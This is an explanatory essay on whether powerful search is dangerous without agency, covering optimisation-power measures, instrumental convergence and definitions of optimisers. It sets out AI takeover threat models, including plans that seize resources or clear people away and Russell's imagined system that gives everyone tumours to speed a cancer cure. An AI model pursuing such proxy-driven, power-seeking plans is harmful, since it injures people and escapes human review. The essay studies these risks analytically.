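# Powerful search as a source of AI danger, and whether optimisation requires agency or intelligence

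## Search, optimisation and agency, and the argument in outline

A search process generates candidates, tests them against some criterion, and keeps or builds on those that pass. Chess programs search through moves, scheduling software through schedules, and natural selection, which nobody directs, through variants of living things. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that a search becomes dangerous once it is powerful enough, because of what it finds. They think it matters little whether the process wants, plans or understands anything. Others think the danger comes mainly from agents, systems that pursue goals, and that a powerful search with no agent around it is much safer. The disagreement matters in practice because several proposals for safe AI rely on using search without an agent.

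### A program that makes timetables

A small school might have 40 lessons to place in a week of 30 periods. If any lesson can go in any period, there are 30^40 possible timetables, or roughly 10^59. Each timetable, workable or not, is a *state*, and together they form the *state space*. Almost all of them are useless because they require some teacher to be in two rooms at once.

A simple timetabling program starts with a random timetable and adds up its faults. It moves one lesson, adds up the faults again, and keeps the change if the total has fallen. It repeats this a million times. The total is the program's *criterion*. Suppose the deputy head counts a double booking as 100 points and each day a part-time teacher has to travel in as one point. Within a few hours, the program has a timetable with no double bookings and very little travelling.

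The deputy head then reads the timetable and sees that the Latin teacher, who comes in for five lessons a week with a single class, has all five on Monday. This is perfect by the criterion, but the points were only a *proxy*, a measurable criterion standing in for what the school wanted, which was for children to learn something that week. The school had no written rule that Latin should be spread over the week, because nobody had imagined a timetable in which it wasn't.

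Five lessons scattered at random over five days would all land on the same day only about once in 625 tries. But every timetable with the best possible score has them on one day, because the teacher has to travel on at least one day. A less thorough search would probably have given the class a better week. The program produced this timetable without having any view about Latin, Mondays or children.

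It did no harm either, because the timetable was still on a screen. The program searches *in a model*, testing descriptions of timetables that affect no child until somebody adopts one. Evolution searches *in the world*, where testing a candidate means that an organism lives or dies.

### Searching, optimising, being intelligent, being an agent

People often use these words as if they came as a set, and much of the argument depends on pulling them apart.

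Optimisation is the broadest of these concepts. *Optimization*, a wiki entry from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, but notes that researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. A ball rolling into a valley fits this description even though it tries out no alternatives, so a thing can optimise without searching. A program that tests three random timetables and prints the best one does search, but so poorly that it hardly optimises.

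An optimised thing also does not have to be optimal. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Better cars are possible, but almost every way of arranging the same atoms gives no car at all, so the designers still hit a very small target. He measures the power of an optimisation process by how small a target it hits, and he defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, meaning power relative to the time and materials spent. A slow, wasteful process can therefore be powerful but stupid, and he describes evolution this way. He also considers breadth. The timetabling program may be very efficient, but only at timetables, while human-like general intelligence works across many domains.

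An agent, as the term is used here, chooses actions by their expected effect on goals that it represents internally. The timetabling program chooses no actions, and its only "goal" is a total that somebody else defined. Other definitions of agency exist, some much looser, and writers who seem to disagree about the danger sometimes disagree only about what the word means. Dovetail treats agents as a special kind of optimisation process that looks especially dangerous, but notes that plenty of optimisation is harmless.

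### The argument in five steps

No single text sets the argument out in full, but several contain most of it. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. A search returns states that score high on its criterion.
2. A search that visits more states, or makes better use of its visits, reaches rarer states.
3. For hard goals in the open world, many high-scoring states are harmful, because the criterion omits most of what people care about and because harmful means often work.
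4. Steps 1 to 3 mention no wants, no foresight and no self.
5. Harm follows when something realises the state, whether that is the search, a user or another system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has held the view longest. He wrote in 2008 that if a merely "mechanical" AI outputs the actions that wipe out humanity, "you are still dead". His colleague Rob Bensinger writes in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger comes from plans that push the world into hard-to-reach states, not from "something murky" about agents or self-awareness. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raemon paraphrases the alignment researcher John Wentworth as saying that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the AI that decides. The essayist Veedrac argues in *Optimality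 is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that strong optimisation brings dangerous things within reach and an agent merely makes them happen.

Among the doubters, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, expects machines to surpass people at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of research while being far less general than most people thought such work would require. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, thinks very capable systems can produce plans without pursuing goals of their own. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of the idea behind step 3 do not establish a claim strong enough to support a prediction of catastrophe.

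### Instrumental convergence

That idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means help with almost any end. Money, for example, helps with both founding an orchestra and winning an election. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes resources, survival, self-improvement and keeping one's goals unchanged. Bostrom's claim is about agents, but step 3 needs a version about plans. Among the plans that would achieve some very hard aim, a large share gather resources and clear away threats, because those steps make plans more likely to succeed. As Bensinger writes in a MIRI essay, the thesis "holds for the plans themselves". Such plans affect people because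 people's bodies, food and air are resources, and because people might get in the way.

### Which steps are in dispute

Steps 1 and 2 are close to true by definition. "High" in step 1 means high among the candidates the search has tested, so a weak search returns something mediocre. Step 2 needs a few modest conditions: the rarer states must exist, the criterion must distinguish them from the common ones, and the search must not get stuck. The timetabling program can get stuck because it moves one lesson at a time and accepts only improvements. It will halt at any timetable that no single move improves, even if a far better one is two moves away. More computing time would not help, though a cleverer method would. None of the doubters bases an argument on these points.

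Most of the dispute is about the claim that many high-scoring states are harmful. The claim has two parts, and a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Thorstad, illustrates both. Someone asks a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test millions of compounds. First, the criterion included a cure and a deadline but left out consent and health, which allowed the plan to score well. Second, the plan scored best because experimenting on everybody would in fact be fast. The Latin timetable had the same structure, though the only harm was one dreary Monday a week.

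Thorstad grants that criteria omit things but denies that they must do so on this scale. A goal like Russell's is crude because a programmer has supposedly had to write it out as a formula, whereas current language models already contain a great deal of information about what people would accept. He put the cancer case to GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model available, and it refused to infect anyone and gave the right reasons. This is decent evidence that a machine can name the values a crude criterion leaves out, and so that a future criterion need not leave them out. It is weaker evidence about search, because step 3 is about ranking, and the model answered a question about tumours without having to rank a million research plans by speed and hand over the top one.

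Ngo objected in the comments under Raemon's dialogue that the argument proves too much. The reasoning looks the same if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a grandmaster at chess", yet machines have been beating grandmasters by search for decades without harming anyone. He guesses that proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, would be safe too. He is willing to concede the point for taking over the galaxy, which is at the other end of his list. This leaves open where between chess and taking over the galaxy the argument starts to work, and why it starts there.

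One answer from the same discussion is that a chess program's state space contains only chess. It includes no state in which the grandmaster is drugged or blackmailed, so no amount of searching will find one. The same is true of all 10^59 timetables. This seems right, and it shows how much step 3 depends on the words "in the open world", but it does not settle the intermediate cases. Medical research interacts with the world in many ways, yet a search for a molecule that binds to a given protein is nearly as closed as chess. There is no agreed measure of how open a problem has to be before searching for a solution becomes dangerous.

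Thorstad, one critic of instrumental convergence, separates three claims that he thinks people conflate: that power would be useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The gap between the first claim and the second is narrower for a bare search than for a person. If the search criterion measures only success, nothing in it counts against a useful crime, and useful steps will turn up in the results because they are useful. But the gap between the second claim and the third is as wide for a search as for a person. A plan to rent a laboratory and a plan to seize every laboratory on Earth both acquire resources, and instrumental convergence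 alone gives no reason to expect the more extreme plan.

Two other papers qualify the idea. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines a formal version and finds some truth in it, but suspects it may predict little because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss and two co-authors (2025) dispute one of the claims usually included in the idea, that a rational agent must preserve its existing goals.

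Step 4, that the first three steps mention no wants or foresight, is plainly true of their wording, but people dispute how far it applies beyond that. The timetabling program needs no foresight, but its problem is tiny and doesn't change. A search able to cure cancer might have to predict consequences, notice surprises and change course, which may make it look much like an agent. Wentworth expects this. In Raemon's paraphrase, he says that whatever optimises efficiently tends towards "consequentialism", meaning choosing things for their expected results. So the supporters claim that removing the agency would not remove the danger; they are not predicting that dangerous systems will lack agency. Ngo is less sure that capability and agency go together at all. He points out that evolution selected humans very strongly for agency, so machines might well beat them at many intellectual tasks with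 much less of it.

Drexler raises a related objection, that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that *act on* final goals and that many discussions drop this condition without acknowledgement. He had already criticised the habit of modelling advanced AI as a single goal-directed mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The objection is a strong reply to arguments about what AI systems will want, but it has less force against arguments about which plans succeed, because a plan that works by seizing resources works regardless of what produced it.

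Somebody still has to carry out the plan, though, which is step 5. Drexler proposes that AI systems draw up competing plans as information, other systems criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems execute limited tasks with limited authority. The deputy head who checks the timetable before pinning it up plays a similar role on a small scale. That check works because anyone can see that five Latin lessons on a Monday is a mistake. Raemon's dialogue raises the question of whether a reader could see what is wrong with a plan to cure cancer, and how many bad plans they would have to read before reaching a good one.

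Drexler does not claim that his arrangement removes every risk, and the harm that worries him most fits the five steps fairly well. Social media companies selected their algorithms for engagement and, by his account, got addiction and polarisation as well. He stresses that these systems had no aims of their own and did what their makers selected them to do. Each recommendation also reaches its user as soon as the system picks it, with no one like the deputy head to read it first.

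## How the power of a search is measured

Step 2 of the argument is that a stronger search reaches rarer states. Most writers who quantify this rarity use a formula that Yudkowsky published in 2008. Anyone can calculate it by hand for a toy problem, and toy problems are also the quickest way to see what the formula leaves out.

### Rarity in bits

The formula, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), needs a ranking of the states by the criterion. It also needs a *baseline measure*, which gives the probability of each state when nothing is optimising. For the school timetables the natural baseline treats all 30^40 as equally likely. One takes the state that the search reached and asks how probable it is that a random state would score at least as well:

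b = −log2 P(a random state scores at least as well as the result)

The number b is the *optimisation power* in bits. If half of all random states would do as well, the result shows 1 bit. If a quarter would, it shows 2 bits, and if one in a million would, about 20. Five Latin lessons fall on the same day by chance once in 625 tries, so that result shows 9.3 bits under a criterion that counts only the teacher's journeys.

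Bits are convenient because scores for unrelated problems can be added. A program that solves one problem to 10 bits and an unrelated one to 20 has shown 30 bits, because the chance of matching both results by luck is the product of the two chances. The score does not depend on the mechanism, so a program, a committee and a breeding population all get the same score for the same result.

The ranking has to be chosen before the outcome is known, though. Any particular run of 30 coin flips has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so somebody who invents the criterion afterwards ("exactly this run") can credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this with a rule from the theory of data compression. A criterion is justified only if stating it makes the whole description of events shorter. Specifying the coin's supposed target takes 30 bits and saves only 30 bits, so it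 fails this test. "As few double bookings as possible" passes because it takes one line to state and rules out almost every timetable.

### What luck alone achieves

The plainest search draws N states at random and keeps the best. How much power should it show?

Label each draw with the fraction of all states that score at least as well. For a random draw this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (ignoring ties), and the best draw has the smallest fraction. The power of a draw is minus the logarithm of its fraction, and the logarithm turns an even spread into an exponential one, the distribution that describes light bulbs failing at a constant rate. The power of the best draw therefore behaves like the lifetime of the last of N bulbs to burn out. If a bulb lasts one unit of time on average, the first failure among N bulbs comes after 1/N, the next after a further 1/(N−1),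 and so on until the last bulb, which takes a whole unit by itself. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which for large N is close to ln N + 0.577. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

expected power of the best of N random draws ≈ log2 N + 0.83

Keeping the best of a thousand random draws yields about 10.8 bits of optimisation, the best of a million about 20.8, and the best of a billion about 30.7. Each further bit requires twice as many draws. The same arithmetic applies when somebody samples many answers from a language model and keeps the one that scores best, with the model's usual distribution of answers as the baseline.

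Each extra bit doubles the number of random tries needed, so random search soon becomes hopeless. Finding the best of the 30^40 timetables, if there is only one, is a 196-bit result. A computer that had tested a billion random timetables every second since the Big Bang would by now have reached about 89 bits, so any process that gets much further has used something besides luck.

### Efficiency

The formula measures only the result, so it needs to be paired with a measure of what went into achieving it. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky divides power by resources. A wiki summary of one of his posts, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, suggests dividing instead by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system.

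Dividing bits by states visited has an awkward result. A blind search of a thousand draws gets 10.8 bits, and the same blind search run for a million draws gets 20.8, so by this ratio the longer run looks about 500 times less efficient although the method hasn't changed at all. A better comparison is with random sampling itself. A result of b bits would take a random sampler about 2^b draws, so if the search visited V states,

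efficiency = 2^b / V

This is the number of random draws that each visit was equivalent to. Blind search scores between 1 and 2, depending on the averaging method, and its score does not change with how long it runs.

### A lock with twenty switches

Suppose a door has a lock with twenty switches, each up or down, and only one combination opens it. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, so an open door is a 20-bit result.

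A machine that works through the settings in any order, without repeats, needs about 524,000 tries on average. Its efficiency is 2.

Now suppose the lock has a display showing how many switches are in the right position, but not which ones. The machine tries any setting and records the number. It then flips the switches one at a time, keeping each flip that raises the number and undoing each flip that lowers it. It undoes a flip in the same try as the next flip, so undoing takes no extra tries. After the first try and nineteen flips, the machine has found the right position for nineteen switches, and the number on the display determines the twentieth. The door opens by the twenty-first try at the latest, so efficiency is now 2^20 / 21, or about 50,000.

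The two machines reach the same state, with the same 20 bits, but one takes 25,000 times as many tries. Neither is an agent. An engineer could build either from a motor, some relays and a counter, and neither would represent the door or predict what any flip will do. The faster machine needs fewer tries because its lock reveals more information, not because the machine is cleverer in any interesting sense.

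The display breaks one 20-bit problem into twenty 1-bit problems. This reduces the number of tries because the tries needed for separate problems add, whereas those needed for the parts of a joint problem multiply. A blind machine needs about a million tries in total to open two plain locks on two doors, but about 550 billion to open one plain lock with forty switches, even though both jobs come to 40 bits.

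### Chess programs and their positions per second

Chess has the best-known real figures for states visited. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, which attributes the machine's strength to brute force. Hsu (1999), one of its designers, reports 2 to 2.5 million positions a second for each of its special chess chips in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, while calling speed important but secondary. The team also tried to build into the chips every consideration that chess books recommend for judging a position.

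Later programs won while examining far fewer positions. In 2006 Deep Fritz played the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, from a personal computer. It examined only 8 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue*, a fan-edited wiki page on Fandom. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), gives AlphaZero's speed as about 60,000 positions a second. Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network of its own.

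Per second, AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish and about one three-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. These figures don't measure efficiency in the strict sense, because nobody has worked out what share of random play would do as well as these programs. AlphaZero also ran a large neural network on specialised chips for each position, so it used far more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computing. It had already played 44 million training games against itself, and whether to count those games depends on the question being asked. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the program had to search afresh in every game.

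### What makes a visit worth more

The simplest source of efficiency is feedback like the lock's display, which lets each try give information about untried settings. Many real problems provide similar feedback. The timetabling program's total is a sum of many small penalties, and moving one lesson changes only a few of them, so a timetable one move away from a good one is usually fairly good too. Engineers say that a problem like this has a smooth landscape.

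Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, proves when it helps to search close to the best state found so far. Neighbouring states must tend to have similar scores, and states must become rarer as their scores approach the maximum. The lock with a display meets both conditions. With 17 switches right, flipping one at random improves the score 3 times in 20, while a completely random setting beats 17 about once in 5,000. With only 5 switches right, a random setting improves the score 98% of the time and a random flip only 75%. Wallace therefore starts his searches from states that are already reasonably good. His proofs do not cover dead ends, such as the timetable that no single move improves.

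Heuristics and learned models also reduce the number of states a search has to visit, by ruling out or ranking states before the search tests them. The advice in chess books is a heuristic, and AlphaZero's network is a learned model. Both store the results of earlier trials, by people over several centuries or by a machine playing itself.

### No free lunch

No method searches everything efficiently, as David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of states, all methods that never revisit a state perform equally well, including blind search.

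Wallace uses a sharper version of the result, which holds for any family of problems that contains, along with each scoring function, every reshuffling of the same scores among the states. Suppose the maker of the lock shuffles the display's readings at random, so that each setting shows the count that belongs to another. The door still opens at exactly one setting, the one that shows 20, and just as many settings show 19 or 18 as before. But the reading at one setting no longer helps predict the readings at its neighbours, so the 21-try method does no better than guessing and needs half a million tries, like every other method.

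The theorems therefore rule out only efficiency without assumptions. A method can still be extremely efficient on locks with honest displays, on chess, or on the many problems in which similar things behave similarly, and the theorems set no limit on how efficient it can become. Anyone who cites them as proof that no machine could search the real world much better than people do would have to show that the real world resembles the shuffled lock, and people's own success at engineering suggests that it doesn't.

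### What the baseline decides

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the school adds thirty night-time periods to its list, in which no teacher will work. There are now 60^40 possible timetables. The program prints the same timetable as before, but its search now measures 40 bits more, because it could have printed many more bad ones.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If every state is given equal weight, pressing the first button shows vastly more power, even though both are equally easy to press. A more realistic baseline helps, since it can make a taco less likely in the desert than in Berkeley. But the commenter replies that finding the right default probabilities is then the whole problem, because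 anyone who knows them already knows most of what makes one task harder than another.

Abram Demski's essay *Meaning & Agency* (2023), quoted in a comment under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), illustrates how hard it can be to choose a baseline. A passenger in a strange city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but she can predict that they will reach the airport. To score the driving, she compares it with turning at random. But she already expects the friend to drive competently, so she has to set that belief aside while keeping all her others. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need a way to detect agents. If he is right, a measure that seems neutral about agency may need the concept to set its baseline. This difficulty doesn't arise for locks and timetables, where counting states is enough.

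The baseline also affects what a high score is evidence for. Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence that some optimiser produced it. A commenter under his post points out an exception. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser being present, however unlikely the result was by chance. Yudkowsky says nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offers it as an ideal for judging rougher estimates.

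### Power and effort

The 2008 formula doesn't count trials. Critics noticed early that this gives the highest possible score to an exhaustive search, which tests every state. In the discussion under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant answers that the result already reflects time limits. In their example, an AI that somebody destroys after a year, while it is still working through its list, has achieved nothing. This answer works for a particular machine with particular hardware and a deadline, but it doesn't give a score to an algorithm in the abstract.

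Another comment there compares two tasks for a program. The first is to find the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total, and the second is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, which gives them the same number of bits. But the first takes only subtraction, while no known method solves the second quickly for all large formulas.

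A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post separates *power*, which an observer can see in a search's results, from *effort*, which depends on the particular searcher and how many steps it takes. Power is usually what matters for harm, since a wasteful search can hurt a victim as much as an efficient one, but effort matters more for prediction because it determines whether a given amount of computing is enough to reach a given state. Wealth complicates measuring power by results because, as another commenter observed, rich people also bring about improbable things, often by paying someone else to do the searching.

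### Rank without distance

The formula uses only the ranking of the states, so it doesn't measure how much better one cure is than another. Armstrong objects that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find, but only slightly better than the human one, "is not one to fear".

According to a reply under his post, the fault lies in the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This seems right, but it is consistent with Armstrong's point, since it accepts that bits and benefits can be completely unrelated. His example also assumes that only the criterion matters. The extra ten thousand bits might bring a negligible improvement by the criterion but greatly change something it leaves out.

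Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation, defends ranking states without assigning them numerical utilities. The reasoning appears in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. Choosing between a gamble on B or D and a gamble on A or E requires knowing how much better E is than D, and an agent often has to make such choices. Natural selection doesn't have to make them, because variants simply appear and some of them die, which requires only a ranking. On this view, numerical utilities are needed in the theory of agents but not for optimisation in general.

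### Attempts at a better measure

Several people have tried to account for the size of improvements. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) was an early attempt. As *Optimisation Measures* reconstructs it, Altair tentatively divided the rate at which expected utility rises by its current size, so adding 100 to every utility changes the result. The researcher John Wentworth showed how to translate utilities into description lengths, measured in bits, but each extra bit then corresponds to one extra unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the measured power.

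*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. This removes both problems but creates another, because adding an imaginary outcome that is extremely bad and has no chance of happening pushes the measured power of everything towards zero.

*Optimisation Measures* then asks whether any measure could satisfy everybody. It lists six formal conditions:

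- small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the answer
- multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing
- adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing
- leaving expected utility where it was counts as zero optimisation
- higher expected utility always counts as more
- the score of a gamble between two actions is the weighted average of their scores.

The theorem is that a measure meets all six conditions exactly when it is expected utility, rescaled and with its zero at the default. The six conditions are therefore compatible, so "impossibility" is a slightly strong word. The conflict arises with a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird, because rescaled expected utility is not very interesting. The post claims only moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven.

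Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six, and a small example shows one of these failures. Suppose three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. One action makes the middle outcome certain, so its expected utility is 3 and its power is 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst, so its expected utility is 2 and its average power is 0.79 bits. The second action is worse but scores higher, because the score depends on how rare the best outcome is and not on how little utility it adds over the middle one.

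In the same post, Scott Garrabrant proposes a measure that does not meet the condition about gambles. It is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have achieved an equally good expected result, so an action that changes the world drastically for a small gain scores low. A commenter questions the whole approach, asking why an armed robbery that the robber gets away with should count as *less* optimisation than a menial job if the job pays better. One answer is that only useful optimisation deserves credit. But for someone worried about dangerous searches, the difficulty of the outcomes a search can bring about matters at least as much as their usefulness.

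### Bits and danger

None of these is a measure of how dangerous a search is. A pack of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so a child who sorts one by suit and number, following a rule that specifies every card's place, has achieved 226 bits of optimisation. That is more than it takes to find the best of all 30^40 timetables, but sorting cards is harmless. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky gives the example of a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, which takes only one bit to set.

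Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesises that people could safely build very powerful systems that optimise arbitrarily strongly along a few dimensions of the world and leave the rest alone. The card-sorter shows that such optimisers exist, but it is much less clear that one could do medical research. The idea also lacks a proper definition, which Dovetail speculates systems theory could help to provide.

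Armstrong suggests measuring how far a system moves the world from its present state. This measure would rightly rank the sorted pack near zero, but it would rank a cheap, universal cure for cancer very high. It therefore identifies large effects without distinguishing the bad ones from the good.

Step 3 depends on a different quantity, the share of harmful states among those that score at least b bits, and on how that share changes as b grows. The share is zero for the cards at every value of b, but for the Latin lessons it rises from one in 625 among random timetables to 100% among perfect ones.

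## Whether optimisation requires an agent or intelligence

Neither of the machines that opened the twenty-switch lock was an agent, so optimisation can clearly happen without one. It is less clear whether this holds for problems as large and open as medical research, or whether optimisation without an agent can be dangerous. The answers depend partly on definitions, and the definitions in use differ even on very simple cases. Five examples make a good test: a ball rolling downhill, a thermostat, a program that sorts a list, a chess engine and a person.

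### Settling on a target

The researcher Alex Flint defines optimisation without reference to an optimiser. In his definition, a physical process counts as an optimising system if part of the world reliably ends up in one of a few target states. It must do so from a wide range of starting points, which he calls a "basin", and even if something disturbs it on the way. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes this definition as one of the clearest and most popular.

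The ball qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts in the valley and however often somebody nudges it. A thermostat qualifies together with its heater and its room, since the temperature recovers after somebody opens a window. A chess engine and its board also qualify, at least against a weaker opponent, whose moves are the disturbances. A person who finds the shop shut and goes to another one qualifies easily.

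Sorting programs are harder to classify, as three ways of ordering a pack of 52 cards show. A *neighbour-swapper* goes through the pack repeatedly, swapping any two neighbours that are out of order, until a whole pass finds nothing to swap. A *merger* sorts small piles and merges them into larger ones, never returning to a pile it has finished. A *shuffler* shuffles the whole pack, checks whether it is in order, and repeats until it is. If somebody exchanges two cards halfway through, the neighbour-swapper corrects them on a later pass, but the merger will usually finish with mistakes in the pack. Under Flint's definition, the neighbour-swapper is therefore an optimising system and the merger hardly is, even though they produce the same pack when nobody interferes. The shuffler is the most robust of the three, because it builds up no partial order that a disturbance could undo.

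Flint applies the definition to whole systems, so nobody has to identify which part does the optimising. This suits a tree, which grows towards a mature shape without any one part directing the growth. The definition is also broad enough that a metal bar heated at one end seems to qualify, since it settles to an even temperature and does so again if reheated.

Flint also grades systems by how small a change would give them a different target, which separates the test cases better than the definition alone. Redirecting the ball requires reshaping the valley, but redirecting a thermostat only requires turning its dial. Reversing one sign in a chess engine's scoring makes it play to lose. NicholasKees and janus point out that a target built into a search method would limit it to one kind of problem, so a general-purpose search has to take its target as an input and has no goal until somebody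 supplies one.

### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* warns against identifying optimisers only by their results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, which a random piece of plastic would almost never do. Yudkowsky's compression rule excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more briefly than any account of its aims. Filan is uneasy about this answer, so he offers his liver as a harder case. It is a complicated organ, and he couldn't earn anything without it. It therefore makes his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, but it isn't optimising his income.

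A commenter on Filan's post suggests that an optimiser must sense the state of some system, have at least two behaviours that affect it, and connect the sensing to the behaviour in a way that tends to raise some score. The cap fails this test because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses blood, which is a very poor proxy for a bank account, so it doesn't count as optimising one. The thermostat is an optimiser by this test and the ball is not, which is probably how most people would sort them. Another commenter looks at the range of circumstances, including hostile ones, in which a thing does its job, and the cap does badly by that measure too.

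*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper about optimisers that might arise inside trained neural networks, sets a much stricter condition. A system counts as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The thermostat no longer counts, because it compares no alternatives. The chess engine still does, and so does the shuffler, because it generates whole packs and checks each against an explicit standard. The merger does not count, which is rather awkward because it works far better than the shuffler.

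The stricter condition is still useful because a system's internal structure is evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. NicholasKees and janus compare a chess program that looks up openings in a memorised book with one that works them out by search. The searching program could be much shorter than the book, though it needs more computation to run. Somebody who saw only standard openings could not tell the two programs apart. But if the opponent plays something that isn't in the book, the first program has nothing to look up, while the second can still search for a move.

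Applying a structural test to a trained network is hard, however. Researchers often train a *probe*, a second, simpler program, to read a concept off the network's internal activity. NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe may seem to detect "king safety" in a chess network when it is detecting the number of pieces left on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety. They also doubt that anyone has a good enough idea of what search looks like when a network has learned it. An image classifier starts with a vast range of possible pictures and narrows it down, layer by layer, to one label, yet hardly anyone regards this as the kind of optimisation to worry about.

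### Choosing among candidates and steering events

Abram Demski thinks the word "optimisation" covers two different activities. *Selection vs Control* describes *selection* as constructing a candidate, getting feedback on how good it is, and trying again. The candidates don't affect one another, and only the final output matters. The timetabling program is a clear example. A heat-seeking missile is an example of *control*. It has sensors, fins and only one flight, so every adjustment counts and it can't go back and try a different one.

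The bits measure works much better for selection than for control. In selection, the possibilities are given explicitly, so anyone can compare the output with a random candidate. Demski points out that for a control system like the missile, an analyst has to imagine flights that never took place, and there may be no single correct way to do that.

The same system can do both. A chess engine steers a game in which it cannot take back its moves, but it picks each move by testing many on an internal board. Demski considers this the best known way to build a very powerful controller, and he thinks such a system is clearly agent-like. However, he suspects that things become agent-like somewhat before that point. A plant contains no explicit target, but it achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings.

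The table gives the verdicts on the five cases. "Agent" has the meaning used so far, which requires goals represented internally.

| Case | Settles on a target | Selection | Control | Internal search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat and room | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Sorting program | depends on the method | only the shuffler | perhaps the neighbour-swapper | only the shuffler | no |
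| Chess engine | yes, against weaker players | yes | yes | yes | within the game |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | often | yes |

Only the row for the person shows full agreement. The chess engine is the most useful case for the argument about danger, because it technically meets the definition of an agent but has never hurt anyone.

Some problems have features of both selection and control. Demski's example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler can try any machine at any time, as in selection, but Demski counts the problem as control because each pull wins or loses real money. Russell's imagined cancer cure has the same structure. The system looks for a drug by testing millions of compounds on people, which would be a sensible way to select one if the tests were harmless.

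### Searching in the world and in a model

John Wentworth makes a related distinction between searching the territory and searching a map. To find the heaviest of fifty suitcases, a porter can lift them two at a time, keeping the heavier one each time. Or he can weigh each suitcase once, write down the weights, and look through the list. The list takes some effort to make, but if somebody later wants the suitcase closest to 20 kilograms, the porter can find it without lifting anything again.

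A search that tests options in the world uses no model, so a bad model can't mislead it, but every test requires a real event. A search in a model takes few resources but, as Demski says, its results can only be as good as the model. Internal search therefore doesn't guarantee power over the world. A commenter under his essay points out that a system might search hard for excellent plans and yet optimise nothing outside itself, because its model doesn't match its surroundings.

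A good search can also work without generating whole candidates. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (2022) complains that many people picture only "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete solutions and discards the bad ones. His counterexample is a person planning a trip to the supermarket. Her calendar is nearly full, so she settles the time first. There are a dozen shops around, so she can choose one later. She will be buying frozen food, so she needs a gap just before she goes home. Each of these thoughts eliminates an enormous number of possible trips without her having to imagine any of them in detail.

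Wentworth thinks this is what makes search workable in large spaces. Generating plans at random works very badly when many features all have to be right, so he thinks most of the effort goes into breaking the big problem into small ones. Once a subproblem is small enough, he has no objection to generating solutions at random. A commenter adds that chess players do sometimes run through candidate moves one by one, and remembers Magnus Carlsen saying that this takes effort.

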